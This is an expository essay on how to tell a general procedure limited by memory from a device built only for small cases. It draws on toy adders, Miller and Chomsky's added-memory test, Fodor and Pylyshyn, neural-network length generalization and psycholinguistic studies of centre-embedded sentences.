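# Competence and performance in procedures that fail beyond a bounded range

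## What is in dispute when a procedure works only up to a certain size?

Many procedures give right answers on small inputs and wrong answers on large ones. A person who easily adds two-digit numbers in her head loses track at seven digits, and a neural network that adds eight-digit numbers perfectly may fail at twelve. The dispute is whether the system has a general method but runs short of memory, time or precision, or never had a general method, only something that covered the small cases. The terms used in this dispute come from linguistics, where competence is the rules or knowledge a system has, apart from limits on memory, time and attention, and performance is what the system actually does under those limits. A procedure's bounded range is the input lengths or number sizes up to which it gives right answers.

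Three machines show why the two explanations are hard to separate. Each takes two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and prints their sum.

1. The table holds 1,000,000 stored answers, one for each ordered pair of numbers. Given 478 and 356, it goes to row 478, column 356, and prints the entry there, 834.
2. The circuit consists of exactly three column-adders wired in a row. A column-adder takes two digits and a carry (0 or 1) and gives one digit and a new carry. For 478 + 356, the ones column turns 8, 6 and 0 into a 4 with a carry of 1. The tens column turns 7, 5 and 1 into a 3 with a carry of 1, and the hundreds column turns 4, 3 and 1 into an 8. If the hundreds column also produces a carry, it becomes the leading 1 of a four-digit sum.
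3. The program has one copy of the column rule and a loop. It starts at the ones column with a carry of 0, applies the rule, writes the digit, keeps the carry, moves one column left, and stops when no digits remain. Its memory has room for only three digits of each number.

These three machines give the same answers to all million possible questions, so nobody can tell them apart that way. Timing them might help, since a carry takes time to travel along the circuit, but a builder could slow all three to the same pace.

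A lookup table, a circuit and a program that add numbers of up to three digits all fail on 1204 + 87. The table has no row for 1204, the circuit has no wire for a fourth digit, and the program has no memory cell for one. The repairs differ. Four-digit numbers form 100,000,000 pairs, so the table needs 99 million new answers, which cannot be looked up in the existing entries. A table for two $n$-digit numbers needs $10^{2n}$ entries, a hundredfold increase with every digit. The circuit needs one more column-adder, identical to the three it has, which somebody must build in. The program needs more memory cells, but its code stays the same.

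The circuit is harder to classify. It follows the carry rule as faithfully as the program does, and it is not a table of sums, since the column rule has only 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry) and a table would need a million stored answers. Yet no extra memory would let it add four-digit numbers, because its wiring sets the limit. A bounded device therefore need not be a table. It can use the same rule as a general method and still cover only small cases until someone rebuilds it.

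The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), drew a similar contrast with two books. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A directs him through nested chapters and sections to a printed sum. Book B gives him a 10 × 10 grid of digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque grants that both books present "algorithms of a sort", but holds that only the reader of Book B adds. His main objection to Book A is that it would need $10^{200}$ entries, more than the universe has atoms, so the claim that one could produce sums by pure lookup depends on a book that cannot exist. He anticipates the objection that a small Book A would be easy to make, and answers that the large one is still impossible. This answer works for his example but not for the table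 above, whose million entries would fit on any phone. Book B is closer to the circuit than to the program, because its instructions are for exactly ten columns and a reader who followed them exactly would not know what to do with an eleventh.

### Functions, procedures and limits

A function pairs each input with exactly one output but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. An algorithm is a finite list of definite steps for doing so. The philosopher John Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a small example in which the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 go to 4, 6, 8 and 10. "Double the input, then add two" and "add one, then double" are different algorithms for the same function, so they agree on every number. A memorized list of the four outputs agrees with them on those four inputs but gives no output for 5. Of these differences, only the one between computing and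 memorizing shows up as a difference in range.

A lookup table stores one answer for each input and computes nothing. A general procedure is a finite set of steps that gives the right answer for inputs of any size if it has enough memory and time. A resource limit is a cap on memory, time, precision or output length that someone can change without changing the steps. So the program is a general procedure under a resource limit. Neither that description nor "lookup table" fits the circuit well, because its steps are right but raising its cap means altering the device.

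Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) introduced the terms competence, defined as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", and performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. It set aside memory limitations, distractions and slips as "grammatically irrelevant". Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist, like the child learning the language, has to work back from it to the rules the speaker has mastered. Critics have complained that this turns performance into a wastebasket for whatever the theory of rules cannot handle. The same complaint applies to machines. Anyone can credit the table with a competence for all of arithmetic and attribute its lack of an answer for 1204 to a shortage of entries. That claim of competence explains nothing unless something independent of the failure supports it.

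### Length and magnitude

"Size" can mean the length of the input, which is the number of symbols the device has to take in, or the magnitude of the numbers those symbols stand for. The two are easy to confuse because they grow together in ordinary notation, but a long input can also represent small numbers. The sum 0007 + 0005 is only 12, yet the program with three cells per number has no room for the numbers as written. By contrast, a device that reads a list of single digits one at a time and keeps a running total in a three-digit store is limited by magnitude. It can read five thousand zeros and remain correct. It is also correct after 111 nines, which total 999, but goes wrong at the 112th. The length of the list matters only because long lists tend to have large totals.

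### What a trained network is

Anyone can settle what each of the three adders does by looking at its design. Nobody writes the steps of a neural network, however. Its designer fixes only a general form of calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, that contains a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program then runs the network on examples, each an input with its correct output. It compares the network's output with the correct one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Whatever method the network ends up with is implicit in the final weights.

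Text enters a network as tokens, which may be single characters, words or chunks of words. OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, for instance, cuts a long number into groups of three digits, with any leftover digits at the end. The network represents each token as a list of numbers.

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and keeps a single state, a list of numbers of fixed length, which it updates at each step:

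$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, and $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ are the states before and after it. The same $F$ applies at every step, so the network can run on an input of any length. If the digits of two numbers arrive in pairs, starting from the ones column, the state only needs to record the carry, and one rule works for numbers of any length. If the second number arrives only after the first has ended, the state must hold the whole first number, which a state of fixed size and precision cannot do for every length.

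A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such running state. It looks back over the tokens directly, by an operation called attention. For the token at position $i$, attention forms a weighted average

$$a_{i1}v_1 + a_{i2}v_2 + \dots + a_{ii}v_i$$

in which $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from the token at position $j$. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $a_{ij}$ is larger the better token $j$ matches what token $i$ calls for, by a measure that training has shaped. (Some transformers average over the whole input, later tokens included.) The network repeats this through a fixed number of layers, with further calculation on each token in between.

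Attention computes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so on its own it would treat the digits of 37 and 73 alike. Transformers therefore need a position encoding, a signal marking each token's place in the input. Some versions add a distinct pattern of numbers for each position, and others adjust the attention coefficients according to the distance between two tokens. An input longer than any in training has positions or distances that training never covered, which is one suspected source of failure.

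### Inside and outside the training range

Neural networks often score near 100% on inputs of the lengths they trained on but do far worse on longer ones. Success on longer inputs is called length generalization. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested for it with 20,910 models and 15 tasks, training on sequences of up to 40 symbols and testing on sequences of 41 to 500. In binary addition, where guessing gets half the digits right, the best transformer scored 54.3% and the best plain recurrent network 50.3%. A recurrent network with an added memory tape it could write to and read scored 100%. These are the best results from ten random starting points, so bad luck in training is unlikely to explain the failures. The researchers took success on the long inputs as strong evidence that a network had found the correct algorithm, but conceded that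 a test up to length 500 cannot establish this for arbitrary length. Any test that stops at a finite size has the same limitation.

More recent designs show the same gap. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports six architectures that all reached 100% on sums of one to eight digits, with each digit scored separately and the correct preceding digits supplied. All six were less accurate on longer numbers. Results were more mixed on parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. One bit of memory, flipped at each 1, is enough to solve it for strings of any length. On strings of 256 bits, two of the architectures scored 100%, one scored 50%, which is chance, and the other three averaged between 67% and 84% with very wide spreads. Some of these networks had been perfect at the training lengths but performed differently from one another beyond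 them, much as the three adders would if each had more memory.

One experiment separates the bound on length from the bound on magnitude. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in a fixed format such as 49+07=056. It got 92% of them exactly right. When the same sums were written with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, the score dropped to 0.08%. The numbers were the same, and every one of the 200 column cases had occurred in training, so a missing digit fact cannot explain the drop. Adding the longer format to the training data, still with numbers no larger than 99, raised the score on those sums to 44% but lowered it on the original sums to 59%. The network scored zero on genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds. It was therefore limited first by layout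 and then by magnitude. Because the model is so small, these figures are weak evidence about large models, but they do show that a network can meet every case of the column rule in training without acquiring a rule it can apply to another column.

Large language models tend to decline more gradually. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several leading models of 2025 a hundred sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a model that could run code, and even that one made some errors. Most of the mistakes looked like slips in ordinary long addition, in which the model misaligned the two numbers or got a close carry wrong, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. The close-carry errors were largely consistent with a constant chance $p$ of a slip at each such column, which gives a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of getting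 through $n$ of them without error. At $p$ = 2% and $n$ = 20 that is about two in three. A sound method with occasional slips would produce a similar curve, so falling accuracy is not by itself evidence that a model lacks a method.

If the scores leave the matter open, researchers can look inside the network, as with the adders, but they disagree about what they would have to find there. On the standard view, as Morrison sets it out, a network implements an algorithm when it has parts that correspond to the steps, and for the vast majority of networks nobody has found such parts. On a second view, only inputs and outputs matter, including how the network handles new inputs, so "double, then add two" cannot be distinguished from "add one, then double". Morrison himself proposes to judge by how fast the network learns related tasks. A network that computes $2(x+1)$ should need only one adjustment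 to reach $4(x+1)$, one that computes $2x+2$ should need two, and one that has memorized four answers should need four. He trained two small networks on $2x+2$ from different starting weights, and the first was quicker to learn mappings such as $4x+4$, the second mappings such as $4x+2$. This test could expose a memorized table without any questions from outside the range. However, it makes the algorithm depend on the learning rule and the training data, which Morrison accepts and many readers will not. A network with one input and one output is also much simpler than a language model. In 1963, George Miller and Chomsky proposed giving the device more memory, leaving its rules alone, and seeing whether it then handles larger cases.

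## How can a rule short of memory be told from a device built for small cases?

In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), Miller and Chomsky argue that a device whose memory is limited cannot generate every grammatical sentence of a human language without also generating ungrammatical ones. Human memory is limited too, but Miller and Chomsky conclude that a speaker can still have the rules of the language and lack the memory to apply them. They find this no more surprising than the fact that someone who knows arithmetic perfectly gets many sums wrong in her head.

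They then describe two devices. F contains the rules of arithmetic but has computing space for only some of the sums. F* is designed to handle exactly those sums. An examiner who sets one sum after another finds no difference, since both devices succeed and fail on the same sums. Language has a matching pair: M stores a grammar but has space to analyse only some of its sentences, while M* is designed to handle just those sentences. When someone supplies memory aids, F and M improve "without additional instruction", whereas F* and M* "must be redesigned". Supplying the aids and checking for this difference is called the added-memory test.

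F and F* therefore behave alike only while their memory stays fixed. We can tell them apart by enlarging the memory, which requires finding it but not reading the rules inside the device.

Miller and Chomsky add that F and M are the only psychologically relevant models, because people can do more when given memory aids and only F and M explain why. They treat this gain as common knowledge and cite no experiment for it at that point. If a creature or machine showed no such gain, the same argument would count against calling it an F, so the argument does not justify calling every bounded device an F.

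### A machine for each depth

For language, Miller and Chomsky could say exactly what "more memory" means. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can handle many long sentences but has trouble with centre-embedding, which places a clause in the middle of another clause of the same kind, as in "the rat the cat chased died". Miller and Chomsky call this self-embedding and measure its depth. A sentence has depth $m$ if the longest chain of nested phrases of the same kind in its structure contains $m + 1$ phrases, where each phrase after the first lies inside the one before, with other words of that phrase on both sides.

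The construction T(G, m) takes a grammar G and a number $m$ and returns a finite machine. The machine reads a sentence once from left to right and gives a structure that G assigns to it, as long as that structure is no deeper than $m$. Every sentence has finite depth, so for every sentence there is a large enough $m$.

Nested brackets make a small example. Let G have three rules, in which S stands for a sentence:

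- S → `(` S `)`
- S → `{` S `}`
- S → `x`

The rules generate `x`, `(x)`, `({x})` and so on, and the depth is the number of bracket pairs around the `x`. A simple machine for this grammar keeps a store of the brackets still open. An opening bracket goes on the end of the store if there is room. The `x` switches the machine from opening to closing. A closing bracket must match the last one in the store, which the machine then removes. If the store is empty at the end, the sentence is good. Here is what happens to `({(x)})`, which has depth 3, when the store holds two brackets and when it holds three:

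| Symbol | Store, m = 2 | Store, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | `(` |
| `{` | `({` | `({` |
| `(` | no room, machine stops | `({(` |
| `x` | | `({(`, now closing |
| `)` | | `({` |
| `}` | | `(` |
| `)` | | empty, sentence accepted |

The rules for opening, switching and closing are the same in both columns. The machine with two places accepts `({x})`, and it needs only a third place to accept the longer sentence. A device like M*, by contrast, can be a list of seven sentences, because G generates exactly seven of depth 2 or less. G generates eight more at depth 3, and the list is no help in finding them.

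A finite automaton, however, has no separate store, so it needs a separate state for everything a store could contain. With two kinds of bracket and room for $m$ of them, there are $2^{m+1} - 1$ possible contents, and twice that many states, since the machine must also distinguish opening from closing. That makes 14 states at $m = 2$, 30 at $m = 3$ and 4,094 at $m = 10$. To get from $m = 2$ to $m = 3$, someone who had only the wiring diagram of the 14-state automaton would have to add 16 states and connect them, which looks very much like redesign.

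Miller and Chomsky's claim that the device needs no redesign is true of a machine that keeps its few rules apart from its store. They say the construction can take this form, as a single machine for the whole grammar with a pushdown store (one in which the last item in is the first out) of height $m$. But someone could also have drawn the 14 states of the finished automaton for depth 2 by hand, without ever thinking about depth 3. T(G, m) shows that a grammar and a number are enough to build the machine, but not that any given machine was built that way.

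The linguist Langendoen (1975), in *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules*, considered whether the construction could be what speakers know, and gave three reasons for treating it as a model of performance instead. First, as a model of competence, it would replace a simple theory of grammar with finite automata plus a patch for centre-embedding. Second, the transformations of the grammar of the day, which turned one sentence structure into another, would have to work on sequences of machine states, which he thought possible in principle but very unnatural. Third, the theory of performance would have no clear connection to the theory of competence. If the construction is a model of performance, the connection is plain, because the grammar is used to make its states and instructions.

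### Success at what?

A device's bounded range also depends on what it has to do. Miller and Chomsky give a grammar G with the rules S → aS, S → Sb and S → c, which generates any number of a's, then one c, then any number of b's. An automaton with two states recognizes all these strings, however long. It loops on the a's, moves to the second state at the c, and loops there on the b's. But G also assigns structures to the strings. One derivation of aacbb alternates between the first two rules, starting with S → aS, and gives a structure of depth 2, which the machine T(G, 1) cannot recover. The same string can therefore be within the range of a finite device that only has to accept it and outside the range of another that has to assign it the structures that G does.

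The string has another derivation, of depth only 1, with both a's first and then both b's. T(G, 1) can find this derivation but may not, because it is nondeterministic. At some points several moves are permitted and nothing determines which it takes, so it may start on the alternating structure and get stuck. A failed run therefore proves nothing about the sentence, though a successful one proves that G assigns the structure. Similarly, if a device whose steps involve guessing or chance fails the added-memory test once, that is poor evidence that it lacks the rule.

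Langendoen found a further limit. He showed that if a grammar of this type assigns infinitely many structures, no finite machine can print all of them with every bracket in place. The problem can arise without centre-embedding. With only the rules S → aS and S → c, the string aaac has the structure `(a(a(a(c))))`, and a machine must count the a's to print the right number of closing brackets. Chomsky's machines avoid this by printing the sequence of states they pass through, from which the structure follows by a rule that a finite machine cannot in general carry out. So a finite machine can accept right-branching sentences of any length, in which each new clause comes at the end, but it can bracket them only up to a bound.

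### The test on the three adders

The table, the circuit and the program from the previous section all add numbers up to 999 and fail on 1204 + 87. Suppose someone gives each more memory and nothing else.

The program passes because, with a fourth cell for each number and for the result, its old code can add 1204 and 87. It adds 4 and 7 to get 1 with a carry of 1, adds 0, 8 and the carry to get 9, then copies down the 2 and the 1, which makes 1291. The table fails because, even if an engineer installs blank entries for the new pairs, the one at row 1204, column 87 will still be blank. The circuit also fails, because its wiring sets its limit and it has no memory to enlarge.

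By this test the circuit belongs with the table, although it uses the same carry rule as the program. Miller and Chomsky's wording treats needing instruction and needing redesign as one condition, which obscures how differently the table and the circuit fail. The table needs instruction, in this case new answers, but can keep its mechanism, while the circuit needs new hardware but no new facts about addition.

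One reason to accept the verdict is that a general procedure for addition needs both the column rule and an instruction to move to the next column and repeat until no digits remain. The program has a loop that does this. The circuit has no corresponding part, and whoever adds a fourth column-adder relies on their own knowledge that the pattern continues. If competence belongs to the device rather than its builder, the circuit lacks competence for addition in general.

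The verdict is misleading if it suggests that the circuit has no rule and merely stores its cases. Stabler (2012), in *Patterns and factors in natural systems*, a set of lecture slides on grammar and memory, compares two loop-free automata for sentences of a fixed length $n$. One spells out every sentence separately and needs $n2^n + 1$ states, while the other shares states between sentences and needs $n + 1$. For ten-word sentences, that is 10,241 states against 11. Neither of these can take an eleventh word, however much blank memory is added. Both are devices of the F* kind, but the small one uses a regularity in the sentences that the large one does not.

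So the test correctly shows whether a device has a general procedure, but it is too coarse to settle whether it follows a rule. The size and kind of repair each adder needs to handle a fourth digit are more informative.

### The ideal speaker

In 1965 Chomsky defined the subject of linguistic theory as an "ideal speaker-listener" in a completely homogeneous community, who knows the language perfectly and is free of the limits and slips he considered irrelevant to grammar. Such a speaker is what M would become if $m$ could rise without limit and other limitations were also removed. Extra memory does not improve attention or prevent slips. A person who miscopies one carry in fifty will do so at the same rate on a larger sheet of paper. The added-memory test can therefore support only part of the idealization. Stabler separates three factors in human language (grammar, memory limits and lifespan),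 and a memory aid cannot extend lifespan either.

Chomsky argued that we cannot avoid the idealization by writing the limit into the rules, so that English has no sentences with more than two or three embeddings. He called a sentence acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, and grammatical if the rules generate it. Capping the number of times a rule applies would not exclude all the unacceptable sentences, because a sentence may be just as unacceptable when it results from several different rules, each applied only once. The difficulty comes from how the whole structure fits together. That is a good reason to look for the cause in whatever processes the structure, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty is due to memory.

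### Why Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks must fail

Twenty-five years after the F and F* argument, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a version of it against connectionism, the then newly popular approach of modeling the mind with neural networks. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues that human thought is productive, meaning that under a suitable idealization there is no bound on the number of thoughts a person can have or sentences she can understand. They held that a finite brain can have such a capacity only if it separates memory from program, as a Turing machine does. A Turing machine has a finite set of instructions and a tape on which it reads and writes, and adding tape leaves the instructions unchanged. Adding memory to a finite automaton or a neural network means adding states or units, and new units bring new connections,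 so the result is a different machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks cannot have an expandable memory and hence cannot support productive capacities.

This claim extends the circuit's failure to a whole kind of machine. But a machine without expandable memory can still have an unbounded capacity, because some unbounded tasks don't require growing memory. The recurrent network in the previous section that receives its digits in pairs needs to retain only the carry, however long the numbers are. Stabler gives an example of a four-state automaton that accepts infinitely many sentences. A fixed memory rules out only tasks like the nested brackets, in which the amount to remember grows with the input.

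The claim about networks also depends on what the builder counts as memory. Delétang and colleagues' network with a tape added binary numbers correctly far beyond its training lengths. Its memory is outside its units, so the tape can be lengthened without changing any weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn were not considering networks of this kind, but they accepted that a network could implement a machine with separate memory and program. They said that the mind would then be such a machine, with the network as its hardware. A transformer can look back over an input of any length, but whether it escapes their argument depends on how training affects its handling of new positions.

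Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that no argument in advance of the evidence can settle whether people have an unbounded capacity. One can either infer a finite capacity from finite performance or attribute finite performance to an unbounded competence with limited resources. To support the second view, they point out that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which seems to change what they know. They also favor it on methodological grounds. A theorist who assumes an unbounded capacity cannot explain it by "storing all the pairs that define a function", since no finite store holds them all. She has to state a finite method and, separately, the resources that a person brings to it on a given occasion.

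This is sound advice to theorists, but it excludes the million-entry table by assumption. Anyone who doubts that a given system is general, whether an adder, a child or a trained network, will say that the assumption begs the question. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that an idealization is justified by producing successful science over the long term, and claim that this one has done so, above all in linguistics. Stabler goes further. He holds that the categories of English are recursive and that its speakers have finite lives, and that both statements are true because they describe different factors. He therefore denies that "English has infinitely many sentences" is merely a useful approximation. His evidence is structural. The clause inside "the claim that the claim is funny is funny" looks just like the simple sentence "the claim is funny", and if the two are the same kind of thing, nothing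 in the grammar stops the nesting. This is like finding one column rule and a loop inside the adder, and it does not require anyone to succeed at depth ten.

The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that unbounded capacity is not essential to human computation, since people struggle even with moderate centre-embedding. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a productive competence with restricted resources would lead to the same difficulty, and that other recursive sentences, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, are very easy. The first point is fair, but it shows only that the difficulty is compatible with their view. The second supports them less than they suppose, because the nursery rhyme is right-branching, and Chomsky showed that a device with bounded memory can accept such sentences at any length. The rhyme is evidence of recursion, but hardly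 evidence of an expandable memory, unless listeners also have to recover the full bracketing.

### Which part is the memory?

In the adding program, the line between rules and memory is clear because an engineer separated the code from the memory cells. In other systems someone has to draw that line, and the psychologist Campbell (1998), in *Why Chomskyan Linguistics is Antipsychological*, points out that where it goes can depend on the investigator. A researcher who wants to know whether a seven-year-old can draw a certain inference will treat the child's memory for the premises as a nuisance to control for. A colleague who studies the growth of working memory will treat that memory as the competence and the inference as the nuisance. This is harmless for ordinary research questions, but it is a problem for the added-memory test, because the result depends on which side of the line a component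 falls.

Self-embedding seemed to Chomsky to be harder for listeners than other nesting of the same depth, which a simple shortage of space would not explain. He suggested that the listener has one analytic procedure for each kind of phrase and cannot easily start a procedure while still running it. Lifting that restriction would require more than memory to save the interrupted procedure's place. It would also require changing how procedures start and resume. If a device of this sort did not improve with more storage, it would not clearly fit either of Miller and Chomsky's two categories.

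Campbell's main objection goes deeper. He accepts that a linguist's rules may correctly sort the sentences of a language from the non-sentences, but denies that speakers must therefore have those rules inside them. He points out that a physicist may write equations that describe every sinkerball Greg Maddux throws, and no one would conclude that Maddux knows the equations. This objection has some force against the example of F and F*, because F is stipulated to contain the rules, and whether a real person or network contains them is the question at issue. But the claim that a person has the rules can be tested in a way that the physicist's equations, which imply nothing about what Maddux could do with a notepad, cannot. If she has the rules of addition and too little memory, paper should lengthen the sums she can do by roughly as much as it extends her memory. If it did not, the claim would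 be in doubt.

The other weak point is the word "only" in "only adding memory". Suppose that an operator with pencil and paper uses the million-entry table to add 4650 and 2871. He splits each number into groups of three digits from the right. He looks up 650 + 871, gets 1521, writes down 521 and notes a carry of 1. He then looks up 4 + 2, and 6 + 1 for the carry, and puts the 7 in front of the 521 to get the correct answer, 7521. He can add numbers of any length this way without new entries. The worst of the three adders has become part of a general procedure, but only because the operator supplied the loop and the carrying. If he counts as a memory aid, every device passes the test. To exclude him, one has to judge which part of the help was storage and which was instruction.

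A general method can also be mistaken for a device built for small cases. Suppose a program labels its memory cells with two digits, from 00 to 99. It can use a hundred cells but no more, because it has no label for the next one. Extra memory won't help until someone lengthens the labels, which means changing the code, yet hardly anyone would say that the program had no general method before the change. A Turing machine avoids this problem because it uses no labels and moves along the tape one square at a time.

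People are hard to test for the same reason. Experimenters cannot enlarge a person's working memory by two places and leave the rest alone, as they can with the bracket machine, so they give people paper instead. Paper helps someone who has learned how to lay out a sum on it, with the columns aligned and the carries marked. A child who adds well in her head but has never seen a written sum might gain nothing from a blank sheet, and her failure on longer sums would not show that she lacked the rule.

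## Do human memory limits hide an unbounded ability?

People struggle with centre-embedded sentences at lengths where other sentences give them no trouble. Most readers can understand "the rat the cat chased died" after a moment's thought, but many cannot understand "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", although it only uses the same rule twice. Miller and Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limited memory. Others hold that the human sentence processor, or even language itself, is finite. Still others hold that people need only experience with the sentences of their language, not stored rules.

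### How fast understanding fails

Miller and Isard first documented the difficulty in 1964. They compared recall of embedded sentences with recall of right-branching equivalents and found a sharp drop once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. Larkin and Burns (1977), in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, point out that such comparisons cannot isolate memory, because the two kinds of sentence also require different grammatical analysis.

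Their own experiment took the grammar away. Seventy-nine students took part. Some of them heard lists of four to ten items and had to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on inwards. A listener has to make the same links in "The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled", where the wall crumbled, the tapestry covered it and the curator viewed the tapestry. One group heard only digits, another heard letters followed by digits, and a third heard nouns followed by verbs. A fourth group heard real embedded sentences and restated them as simple ones. Two pairs correspond to one embedding, and five pairs to four. The average number of correct pairs was:

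| Material | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 4 pairs | 5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.89 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Letters, then digits | 1.80 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Nouns, then verbs | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Sentences | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Someone who matches items at random gets one pair right on average, however long the list, so at three embeddings the sentence group did little better than guessing. The noun-and-verb group, which had no sentence to understand, did about as badly. Larkin and Burns found no significant difference between the groups in the rate of decline, and concluded that short-term memory overload is enough to explain why embedded sentences are difficult.

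The comparison with nouns and verbs supports the claim well, but the comparison with digits is weaker evidence. When the number of pairs rose from two to three, pairing efficiency (the share of recalled items that ended up in a correct pair) fell from 95% to 84% in the digit group and from 87% to 55% in the sentence group. After that, the sentence group was so close to guessing that its efficiency could not fall much further.

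The digit group is more informative about competence. Its members had a general rule, because the experimenters had just given them one that works for lists of any length, but they still made mistakes on long lists. A person can therefore have a general rule and apply it reliably only within a bounded range, so a falling score on embedded sentences doesn't show that the listener lacks a rule for them. It doesn't show that she has one either, since the experimenters didn't give the sentence group the rules of English.

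The errors also show that people lose track of how items pair up, even when they remember the items. When they made errors on short lists, they nearly always recalled the items but paired them wrongly. The group given sentences misread nearly 15% of them even with a single embedding. Larkin and Burns suspect that in conversation people depend on context, stress and expectation to understand such sentences correctly.

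### What people write and say

In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Karlsson (2007) analysed 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The deepest examples had three levels and were all written. Multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. No example was built like "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", the illustration linguists usually give. Karlsson concludes that unlimited centre-embedding is not a central design feature of language in use.

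A maximum depth of embedding in a collection of texts is hard to interpret, however, because people also avoid deep structures that they can understand. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports on clauses placed at the end of other clauses in English, Finnish, German and Swedish texts. The grammar sets no limit on the depth of these clauses, but each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to level four or five. A sentence with five levels would therefore be about 2,400 times rarer than a sentence with one ($7^4 = 2{,}401$). Writers avoid going deeper than three levels in syntactically simple styles and deeper than five in complex ones. So a small collection could show a maximum depth even if speakers only prefer shallower sentences.

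In *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) tried to address the problem by using far more text. They ran automatic parsers over encyclopedia and news text in 17 languages, from 1.4 million sentences of Slovenian to 214 million of German. Frequencies fell smoothly between depths of 1 and 20, with no sharp cut-off. Deeper clauses were shorter, by about 23% per level in German, which fits the idea that deeper embedding takes more effort. But in sentences with at least eight embeddings, they found no clear bias towards shallow structures over deep ones with the same number of clauses.

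These results don't overturn Karlsson's ceiling, because Blasi and colleagues counted clauses embedded in the middle of another clause together with those embedded at the end, and only the first kind makes a listener hold an unfinished clause in mind. Some of their deepest examples were also badly processed tables. The results do show that embedding in general has no fixed maximum in writing, which a theory that caps all embedding at two or three levels would have to explain.

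### The verb that nobody misses

English readers tend to prefer double centre-embeddings with a verb missing, even though the omission makes them ungrammatical. For example, they tend to prefer "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" without "bit", the verb that belongs to the cat. Gibson and Thomas explained this in 1999 as a memory failure. After three nouns a reader has to expect three verbs, and an overloaded memory loses one of the expectations.

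Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, tested the illusion in seven experiments that recorded reading times and eye movements. Leaving out the middle verb made English sentences easier to process, but German readers did not have the illusion. *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German* argues that memory overload therefore cannot be the cause, because if the forgetting came from a capacity that all humans share, German readers should forget the verb too.

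The same work instead proposes a small recurrent network, which reproduced both the English illusion and its absence in German. The modellers attribute the difference to experience with each language. German puts the verb at the end of most subordinate clauses, so German readers often meet several verbs in a row, which English readers seldom do.

The depth at which people fail seems to depend on what they have read and heard, so it is hard to infer a fixed memory limit from it, like the $m$ in Miller and Chomsky's construction. But a speaker who has rules could also get better with practice at keeping an expected verb in memory, so the German result doesn't show that speakers have no rules. The network does show that a system without a separate grammar can produce the human pattern of errors.

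The two explanations predict different results if someone's memory grows while her experience stays the same. A speaker with rules and a small memory should then understand more deeply nested sentences. The network's only memory is the state that its weights were trained to use, so a larger state would not help it without more training.

### Rumelhart and McClelland's objection

Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that human computation needs an unbounded capacity. Their doubt was part of a wider aim to do without a division between rules and exceptions. In a 1984 passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, Rumelhart wrote that both kinds of behaviour should come out of "the application of a single process".

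Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that a claim of this kind is trivial unless one specifies the level at which it holds. Everyone agrees that a brain is a network of interacting cells. The dispute is over whether the states that represent things, such as words and clauses, interact as the units of a network do or as symbols in a program do. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves noted that one can build any computing machine, even a Turing machine, out of simple threshold units. A recurrent network that makes the same kinds of errors as people is therefore evidence about people only if human representations work the way its units do, and matching error patterns alone cannot establish that.

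Fodor and Pylyshyn's other reply, that right-branching sentences stay easy to understand as they get longer, refutes the view that speakers have a stock of sentence patterns up to a certain size. "The dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" can always be extended with another clause, so it can outgrow any such stock. The reply also shows that the capacity to understand sentences is unbounded in at least one direction, contrary to what Rumelhart and McClelland suggested.

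However, the reply is not evidence for an expandable memory, since the listener can forget the dog by the time she reaches the rat. People also rarely use the freedom that the reply points to, as the sevenfold drop in frequency at each level shows. But this drop need not mean that the next level is harder. If a writer stopped with the same probability after every clause, the frequencies would fall by a constant factor even with no limit.

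### Is the processor finite, or the language?

One can hold that the human sentence processor is finite without claiming anything about the language. Any such processor has a bounded memory, and it may not need much. *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints* (Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues, 2010) describes a model of sentence processing that works with room for only three or four elements. The model rearranges the structure of a sentence so that most new words join a piece already under construction, and only centre-embedding forces it to keep several unfinished pieces apart. Such a model is compatible with Miller and Chomsky's account.

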